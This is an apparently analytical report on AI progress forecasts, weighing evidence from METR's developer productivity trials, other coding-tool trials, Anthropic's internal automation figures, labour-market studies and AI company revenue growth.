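New coding agents soon tested both explanations. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin, who reported both remarks, attributed the change to Claude Opus 4.5. Tens of thousands of programmers used it through Claude Code that month, and some posted whole games and applications that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

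Wiblin could find no progress on the supposed obstacles, including on-the-job learning. He thinks more training made each step of a long task more reliable, until people saved time by delegating well-specified tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it, an agent that gets 98% of steps right finishes 36% of the time. At 99% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.5%, 78%. Halving the error rate twice therefore takes the agent from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, which can look like a breakthrough to users.

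METR's figures support this account. The best 50% time horizon rose by only 0.6 of a doubling between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, so ordinary progress was enough to make coding agents worth using for programmers. Karpathy's reversal mostly reflected a change in how useful agents were to him, and its size is weak evidence of how much the technology changed in two months. His December remark was also about programming, and it gave no new date for agents that could do other jobs.

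The winter's evidence counts against the strong claim that models need on-the-job learning before they can take over substantial work. It counts less against Patel, who had exempted software engineering because so much of its context exists as text. A coding agent can read the whole project, run the tests and see what broke, while the café's manager has no comparable way to find out why customers stay away.

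The claim about training held up better over the winter. 80,000 Hours attributed the new agents' ability to work alone to Anthropic training them specifically for it, not to a sudden spread of ability from reasoning tasks. Tests from later in 2026 also fit the claim, with strong results on code and defined documents and weak ones on management and design. But Fable 5 improved on the Remote Labor Index in kinds of work that developers have emphasised less, which suggests that general improvement also reaches messy tasks, though later and from a lower starting point.

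### Doublings and the late tail

Whether the gap is closing matters as much as its present size. In 2025, METR thought agents might be improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at core function, but from some way behind. A fixed lag like this adds a fixed number of doublings to a forecast. If agents can do messy tasks only an eighth as long as clean ones, they lag by three doublings. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, they would then reach a working month of messy work after 8.5 doublings instead of 5.5, which at 170 days per doubling would take 4.0 years instead of 2.6.

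If messy skills also improve more slowly, the delay grows with the number of doublings needed. At 240 days per doubling, the same 8.5 doublings take 5.6 years. Wiblin considered whether messy skills improve more slowly one of the most important open questions about timelines. He regretted that no existing test could measure this, because clean and messy tasks have no common scale. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores can't show it either while the index's set-up keeps changing.

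A missing ability such as on-the-job learning instead raises the chance that current methods stall. The table starts with a forecast that has the usual lopsided shape, with a median five years away and an 80% chance within ten years. It shows the effect of adding two doublings to the required horizon, and of adding a 25% chance that the milestone requires a method nobody finds within twenty years.

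| Probability that the milestone has arrived | Years, original forecast | Years, two more doublings | Years, 25% chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 7.7 | 8.6 | 17 |

The extra doublings delay every date by about eleven months. The possible stall barely changes the early dates, but it delays the median by two years and more than doubles the wait for 70% confidence. A forecaster can therefore find Patel's argument fairly persuasive and still take an arrival within three years seriously, as Patel did when he called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome".

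Twenty years is much more pessimistic than Patel's forecast, which gave AI a 50% chance of learning on the job by 2032. If his date is right, the need for on-the-job learning would delay a milestone expected in 2030 by only a few years, and would lengthen the late tail less. Like 80,000 Hours, he expected growth in compute to slow around 2030, and he thought the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after that.

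The probability assigned to a stall should also depend on the milestone. It should be much lower for the automated coder than for AGI, because coding agents became useful without learning on the job and coding offers frequent, checkable feedback. Greenblatt thought AI would probably automate AI research fully before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people, because it could compensate with far more computation and practice. If he is right, the difficulty of on-the-job learning makes long delays more likely for jobs like running the café, but has much less effect on when a laboratory can automate its own research.

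## Randomised trials of AI coding tools, and the research speed-up

How soon a laboratory automates its research also depends on how much AI already speeds that research up. The best-known evidence from 2025 is a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took longer to finish their work when they could use AI. When Lifland moved his forecast to a later date in July 2025, he gave this result as one of his reasons. Trials with other designs found that AI made programmers faster, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that it had made them several times as productive.

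### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers through METR's professional networks and by contacting active contributors to popular open-source projects. METR paid them $150 an hour. Most had over ten years of experience, and on average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

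Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested. Because they had defined every task before the toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller ones.

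The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure corrects for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

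The interval only just excludes zero, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even if AI added only 2% to their time, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it), so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

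### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers overrated AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left AI little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI tools lacked context that nobody had written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. The trial was too small to test any single cause properly, and Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

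Inexperience with Cursor could explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before. However, the experienced users slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with the tool. These results only partly rule out inexperience, because 50 hours is a short time to learn a new way of working and each of these groups was tiny.

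The choice of tasks may also have biased the result. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more, because these were hard to define as tasks. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of newer models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. They thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result three months later.

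Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models could speed up even the developers in their trial.

### The follow-up that METR distrusts

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

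METR called the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

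One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose such tasks make up a fifth of a new recruit's normal work, measured by the time it takes without AI. If AI saves 90% of the time on those tasks and 4% on the rest, it cuts total time by 21%. That is an uplift of 1.27, far short of doubling the developer's speed. This calculation doesn't cover the people who refused to take part, and METR suspects they include the most active users of AI.

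*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside re-analysis of METR's data, found a similar overall speed-up, about 6%, according to a summary posted with it. Estimates for different kinds of task and developer range from 5% to 25%. To test how far selection could have lowered the overall estimate, the analyst deliberately chose values that favoured AI, which raised it to about 20%.

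### Trials that found speed-ups

Other randomised trials had found gains before METR's first one. The best known, by Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They recruited 95 programmers through the freelance site Upwork and asked them to write a basic web server. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that programmers with Copilot were 56% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%. The programmers estimated their gain at about 35%, so unlike METR's developers, they underrated the tool.

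Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a more realistic trial at Google. They asked 96 engineers to each add the same logging service by editing ten files that none of them had seen before. Engineers with AI took about 21% less time, but the confidence interval was wide.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random group of their own developers before the rest got it. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. MIT Sloan reported that less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

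The table converts each result into a coding uplift.

| Trial | Work | Result with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | One simple program, written from scratch | 56% less time | 2.3 |
| Paradis and colleagues | One set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time | 1.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more tasks completed | 1.3 |
| METR, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks in projects they knew well | 19% more time | 0.84 |
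| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Their own tasks | 18% less time | 1.2 |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | Their own tasks | 4% less time | 1.04 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. A simple web server resembles many programs in a model's training data, the programmer has no existing project to learn, and the job is done when the code passes automatic tests. METR's developers already knew their code and had to satisfy demanding reviewers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 14 productivity studies. It expressed each effect in standard deviations so that studies with different measures could be compared. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory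 figure differed reliably from zero.

The result also depends on how output is measured. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for each hour of work they had forecast. Because they also took 19% longer, this is roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. Judged by lines of code, these developers would have seemed faster with AI, by about as much as Cui and colleagues found by counting completed tasks. The company figures could therefore partly reflect smaller tasks and longer code, although the increase in completed tasks is probably also a real gain for many developers.

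Developers' experience may explain part of the difference, but the evidence conflicts. Less experienced developers gained most in the Copilot trials, while at Google the engineers who coded for more hours a day seemed to gain more. Across the studies that Maier and colleagues collected, neither experience nor type of tool explained a statistically significant part of the variation, possibly because there were too few studies.

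Maier and colleagues also found that the average gain hardly changed as they added newer studies, and suggested that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. That inference is weak because a running average of all studies to date changes slowly even when newer results differ, and because Copilot was the most common tool in the studies. The studies end in 2025, so they contain little about the coding agents that spread that winter.

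### From coding uplift to research speed-up

Programming is only part of AI research. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the time and AI speeds it up by a factor $u$, work that used to take one unit of time now takes $(1-s) + s/u$. The research speed-up is therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/u}$$

If half of research time is spent coding and coding tasks take 19% longer, the coding uplift $u$ is 1/1.19, or 0.84. The research speed-up $S$ is then 0.91, so research would run 9% slower. With the same share of coding, an uplift of 1.5 would give a research speed-up of 1.2.

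| Coding uplift | Coding is 25% of research | Coding is 50% | Coding is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (METR, early 2025) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.90 | 4.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.33 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall research speed-up. If coding is half of research, even instant coding would only double the pace. Raising the coding uplift from 1 to 4 makes research 1.6 times as fast, and raising it from 4 to 20 brings that only to 1.9. At high uplifts, the forecast depends mostly on $s$, which no coding trial measures.

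The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, one task after another. It may understate the gain, because researchers who can get code with little effort can run extra checks or try ideas they would have dropped. Waiting for a training run counts as non-coding work, and the wait can grow if faster coding leads everyone to queue for the same chips.

### What the slowdown did to forecasts

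In the model behind *AI 2027*, a lower research speed-up at the start delays every later date. But the trial alone justifies a smaller delay than the two years that Lifland added in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. If the research still needed for a milestone would take four years without AI's help, a speed-up that starts at 1.2 and rises steadily by 0.32 a year shortens it to 2.5 years. If the speed-up starts at 1.0 and rises at the same rate, the work takes about 2.8 years, or three months longer. Starting at 0.91 makes the delay five months, but a laboratory wouldn't go on using tools that it knew were slowing it down. The delay would be longer if the trial also led a forecaster to expect the speed-up to rise more slowly, which would be reasonable.

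The result shouldn't lengthen METR's measured doubling time, which already includes any help AI gave researchers during the measurement period. If that help was close to nothing, people and computation produced the whole trend, and the gains from AI assistance were still to come. A forecaster who had extrapolated the trend had little reason to change the forecast.

The method that Kokotajlo adopted in August 2026, which extrapolates from a present coding uplift of 2, depends much more directly on trials like METR's. A rough check is to carry the late-2025 results forward nine months, with the gain doubling every five months as he assumed. The adjusted uplift of 1.27 becomes 1.94, close to his estimate. The new recruits' unadjusted 4% saving becomes only about 1.15, and starting from that figure would delay his date by about 14 months. Most of the difference comes from the treatment of tasks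 that developers refused to do without AI.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a leading laboratory. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

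In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from under 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

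Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. AI systems helped to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that there is no standard method for comparing laboratories. The rise since February is probably too large to be explained by rating errors, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

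AI can write most of the code and still save little time. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of each coding hour typing and the other half deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. If Claude takes over 80% of the typing and nothing else changes, the same work takes 36 minutes, an uplift of 1.7. If reading Claude's code then takes an extra 15 minutes, the uplift falls to 1.2. If coding takes up half of all research time, the research speed-up is only 1.08.

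Anthropic has had this problem. Human code review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and they now have more ideas and tools than they can follow up. An automated Claude reviewer checks changes before they merge, which may relieve some of the pressure. Anthropic found retrospectively that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

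AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned a person to it for that long, so the company didn't gain four years of research.

The automation index has the same limit, because it records how people and AI divide the work but not how long people spend on it. The same index values could therefore go with different speed-ups. If the 26% of work at AL4 needed no human time and people spent as long as before on the rest, research would run 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made work at AL3 one and a half times as fast, research would run about 1.9 times as fast.

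Research judgement is one area where humans' remaining share of the work could shrink. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI can already catch some bad decisions, but these results aren't evidence that it could make most decisions by itself.

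### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made their tasks three times as fast, but when asked about value in three different ways, the median respondent thought AI raised it by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. The value figure is the better proxy for research progress, because AI can also speed up work that adds little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would once have taken days, though the project hardly needed one.

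Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is far from representative. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how much developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's benefit. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

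The median respondent recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial, who were working at about that time, gave a similar estimate, believing AI made them 1.25 times as fast. Measured by recorded time, they were 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. The survey did not check its respondents' estimates against recorded time.

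If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor as the programmers in METR's trial, the fourfold gain in the Anthropic poll would fall to 2.7-fold, which is still much faster than working without AI. This correction is crude, because the Upwork programmers made the opposite mistake and nobody has repeated the comparison with the agents of 2026.

### From outside developers to a laboratory

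METR's 2025 trial measured coding uplift for one kind of developer using one generation of tools, so its result is weak evidence about uplift at an AI lab in 2026. Lab staff can use models before the public can. They also write a lot of experimental code that nobody needs to maintain for years, and AI should be more useful for that. But they know their own code well, and parts of it are large and complicated, as in the trial.

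The trial is better evidence for early 2025, when laboratories had broadly similar models. Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat until 2025, which fits with a small uplift before then. Forecasters who assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a third in early 2025 were probably wrong.

By November 2026, METR's investigation of Anthropic implied a research speed-up of about 1.7. Under the formula, that requires a coding uplift of 5.7 if coding is half of research, or 2.1 if it is 80%. With the corrected poll figure of 2.7, the research speed-up would be 1.5 or 2.0 respectively. The two estimates are compatible because 1.7 falls within that range.

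They are harder to reconcile with Kwa's model, in which doubling human labour raises the rate of algorithmic progress by at most 27%. If the same weights hold for larger increases, a speed-up of 1.7 requires nearly five times as much labour, and far more if labour has the lower weights he also considers. Either AI was already multiplying the labour of Anthropic's researchers several times over, as they say, or research depends less on computation than Kwa assumed, or METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

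A large research speed-up would not by itself make progress keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled the loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product is 0.5, a 10% improvement leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and the total approaches 20%. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Their rough calculation in September 2026 put the loop below the level needed to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. They also allowed for the possibility that AI gets better at research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. In that case, a fast loop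 inside a laboratory would bring forward the automated coder more than AGI.

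## Adoption, output, revenue and labour-market data

If AI makes many workers more productive, the effects should eventually appear in pay, hiring and company profits. Several studies in 2025 found little sign of them, and many commentators concluded that the technology was failing. Over the same months, customers' spending on AI grew faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

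The most careful of these studies came from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours, so the study could compare how pay had changed for chatbot users and non-users since ChatGPT's release.

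By June 2024, a year and a half after the release, the study found no difference between the two groups. The confidence interval excluded average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. For single occupations, it generally excluded only changes above 6%.

Users said chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours, but controlled trials in some of the same occupations had often found gains above 15%. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, the gap arose because the trials concentrated on jobs where chatbots help most and because many workplaces lack the support that trial participants get.

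Pay is a poor measure of productivity because employers need not share the gain with workers. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the gain reached workers' earnings. For a 2.8% time saving, that is a pay rise of 0.1% to 0.2%, far too small for the study to detect. The result therefore rules out workers having captured most of the gain, but gives little information about how large the gain was.

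In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (March 2026), Humlum and Vestergaard extended their payroll records to December 2024. They again found no effect on pay or hours, this time excluding effects above 2%. In the 2025 version they had presented this result as a challenge to "narratives of imminent labor market transformations", but they now argue that firms reorganise work long before pay or hours change. Of the chatbot users, 85% had moved the time they saved to other tasks, and users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. Those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did, but they were too few to shift the average, and people who change jobs often get a raise anyway.

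Both versions use a survey from late 2024, about a year before coding agents spread among programmers, so they are good evidence about the chatbots of that time but provide almost no evidence on whether AI progress slowed in 2025.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Other early studies compared occupations instead of users, and their results conflict. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) compared highly exposed occupations, which language models could affect a lot, with less exposed ones. Their method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the less exposed occupations so that their trend before ChatGPT's release resembles that of the highly exposed ones. After the release, earnings rose in the highly exposed occupations.

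In their "Canaries" series, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in American occupations exposed to AI had fallen sharply since 2022. In an August 2026 update, they reported no widespread displacement, but put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in employment among young Danish workers, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at the same rates as the others. This suggests that something other than chatbot use reduced employment in these occupations. However, their method would miss an effect that reached every employer alike, for example if firms without chatbots also stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The Danish records end in December 2024, well before the period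 covered by the latest American figure.

### Where the 95% figure came from

The widely quoted claim that 95% of AI pilots fail has much weaker support. It traces back to *The GenAI Divide*, a report released in August 2025 by four people connected with Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth and that the rest mostly had little measurable effect on profit. Other outlets reported this as a 95% failure rate. Wiblin (2026) thinks the story contributed to a fall in American technology shares.

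The 5% figure comes from a chart showing how far companies had got with custom AI tools, which they build or buy for a specific task. If the chart describes the 52 interviews behind the report, as Wiblin infers, the numbers are very small.

| Stage reached with custom AI tools | Share of companies | Approximate number out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 31 |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 10 |
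| Deployed them successfully | 5% | 2 or 3 |

The 95% counts companies that never ran a pilot as failures. Among those that did, the success rate was a quarter (5% divided by 20%). This calculation assumes that all three percentages are shares of the same total, and Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that the report left that unclear. Wiblin's assumption that they are is much more likely to be right, because 5% of ten pilots would be half a company. But his 25% is hardly more reliable than the 95%, because two or three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a few per cent to more than half.

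A pilot counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. A pilot that broke even, or was on course to pay off in its second year, counted as a failure. Wharton professor Kevin Werbach read the document several times and found no further support for the 95% figure.

Wiblin noted that the report also failed to disclose a conflict of interest. All four authors were working on AI agent systems, and the report recommended such systems as the remedy and named NANDA among the best routes. Journalists had trouble checking these details because they had to request the report through an online form. Estrada's article gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, while the report gives 52 and 153.

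High failure rates were also not new. Fortune (2025) cited a finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots in 2023 never reached production, and one by S&P Global that companies abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. The definitions differ, so the two figures don't show that failure rates fell, but they also give no sign that rates rose in 2025.

By contrast, a Wharton (2025) survey of about 800 senior decision-makers at American companies, conducted in June and July 2025, found that 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares this result with the 95% figure. The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, since any positive return is a far lower bar than a marked effect on profit within six months. Executives who approved the spending also have reason to report that it paid off.

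### Firms and programmers in 2026

By 2026 more firms were using AI, and using it more widely, but without a visible effect on profits. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged Census Bureau question. That measure counts every firm equally, regardless of size, so it mostly reflects small businesses.

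Large companies are much further along in adopting AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third at smaller ones. The share using AI in three or more parts of the business rose from 51% to 56%. But only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before.

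The share of companies with a profit gain from AI can stay flat while the gains grow, because a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 5% counts once in both years. Company accounts also don't show what profit would have been without AI, and if competitors adopt the same tools, the benefit may go to customers through lower prices. Still, wider use should have given some companies their first measurable gain, so the lack of an increase in the share is mildly discouraging.

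Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap inside software development. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The formula that converts coding uplift into research speed-up gives the same 30% rise if writing code was about 36% of the work of producing a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while leaving the rest unchanged. As at Anthropic, some of the extra activity may also have been work that nobody would otherwise have done. This finding is the most relevant one here to AI laboratories, because it supports assuming a research speed-up well below the coding uplift.

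### Revenue

Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers paid, not what they say about the product. It grew faster in 2025 than forecasters expected, and growth picked up again in 2026. Wiblin calculated at the start of July that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised 700% over the previous six months, or eightfold a year. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters later reported Anthropic's figure for the end of July, and Axios reported OpenAI's in late September. All the figures below are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

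| Date | Companies | Yearly revenue rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | $6.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $47 billion | Wiblin |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | Reuters |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Axios |

If the last two figures are right, revenue more than quadrupled in about nine months, or grew roughly sevenfold a year, compared with 4.8-fold in 2025.

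Growth rates measured over short periods are very unstable. Wiblin put Anthropic's revenue growth over five and a half months at an annualised 8,400%, and pointed out that at that pace its revenue would equal the world's output by early 2028. From May to the end of July, revenue grew only about 1.4-fold, or four- to sevenfold a year, which is still extremely fast but a small fraction of the earlier rate.

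Anthropic apparently didn't achieve its growth by selling below cost. Its gross margin on running models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Wiblin called the claim that AI is useless "effectively a dead argument". Epoch AI saw the revenue as a possible counterexample to Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as slowly as sceptics predict.

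Revenue is much less informative about how fast the underlying technology improves. It depends on prices, on how many chips a company has for serving customers, and on whether a product has just become good enough to be worth buying, as coding agents did in the winter of 2025–26. Customer counts are even cruder. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) announced more than a million business customers in December 2025, but that total would count a firm with five subscriptions the same as one that runs its operations on the models.

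### Weak models, slow organisations or poor measurement

Small measured effects on pay and profit could mean that the models are too weak, that organisations are slow to use them, or that the statistics don't capture the full effects. A forecaster should respond differently to each explanation.

If weak models are the explanation, that would justify a longer required horizon, and so a later date even for milestones inside a laboratory. Executives in the NANDA study tended to favour this explanation, according to Fortune. It was probably largely true in 2024, when models made many more mistakes, but it fits 2026 less well, because customers were rapidly increasing their spending.

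Slow organisations would delay milestones that a forecaster defines by economic effect, such as AI replacing a given share of office workers. The study's explanation was a "learning gap", meaning that companies didn't know how to use the tools or redesign work around them. The Danish surveys partly support this. When employers encouraged chatbot use, the share of workers who had tried it rose from 47% to 83%, and daily use rose from 8% to 21%. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or employment, even at workplaces that combined encouragement with training and their own chatbots. The learning gap has little bearing on the automated coder milestone, because an AI laboratory's staff use the newest models before anyone else and the company has strong reasons to reorganise its work around them.

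A finding that only reflects poor measurement should not change any forecast. The Danish study would have missed a productivity gain several times larger than the one users reported if employers had kept nearly all of it.

### Investment, and who used these data

Economic results can still affect a laboratory's budget. Wiblin estimated that the industry's capital spending would be perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and that the data centres would need to earn roughly that much every year because chips don't last long. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annual revenue run rate above $200 billion by December. If revenue had disappointed, investors might have cut back, and training compute would have grown more slowly.

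The effect on near-term dates would have been modest. If discouraged investors had slowed training-compute growth from Kwa's 2.6-fold a year to 2-fold, the longer doubling time would have delayed a working-month horizon by about three and a half months. If strong revenue raised growth to 3-fold, the date would come forward by less than two months. Even that gain may be optimistic, because more money can't quickly increase the supply of chips. Wiblin reported that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year.

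Revenue matters more for a forecaster whose median is in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours thought a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train by about 2032. By then, investors would probably want evidence that AI could replace human labour on a massive scale. Slow adoption could delay that evidence even if the models were capable enough.

The forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 made little use of labour-market and company studies. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt did not give any study of pay, employment or company pilots as a reason for the change. Lifland cited METR's developer trial, but that is an experiment on programming speed. 80,000 Hours listed the gap between impressive demonstrations and limited change in workplaces among the reasons for longer timelines. It treated the claim that AI makes nobody more productive as a separate story, popular among journalists and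 academics, that "barely interacts" with the technical debate.

Economic data entered these forecasts in 2026, when they pointed to earlier dates. Wiblin put revenue first among the year's new evidence, and the AI Futures Project made it one of three ways to forecast the automated coder. This method requires guessing how much a leading company will earn per year when it reaches the milestone. Starting from Anthropic's $47 billion in May 2026, a company would reach $1 trillion a year in 1.9 years if revenue grew fivefold annually, or 2.8 years if it grew threefold. It would reach $300 billion in 1.2 or 1.7 years. Nobody has observed a company with an automated coder, so the revenue target depends on judgement as much as the required horizon does. A forecaster who dismissed weak company profits in 2025 as irrelevant to research inside laboratories should also be cautious about strong sales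 in 2026, though sales of coding agents are more directly related to the milestone than the pay of Danish office clerks.
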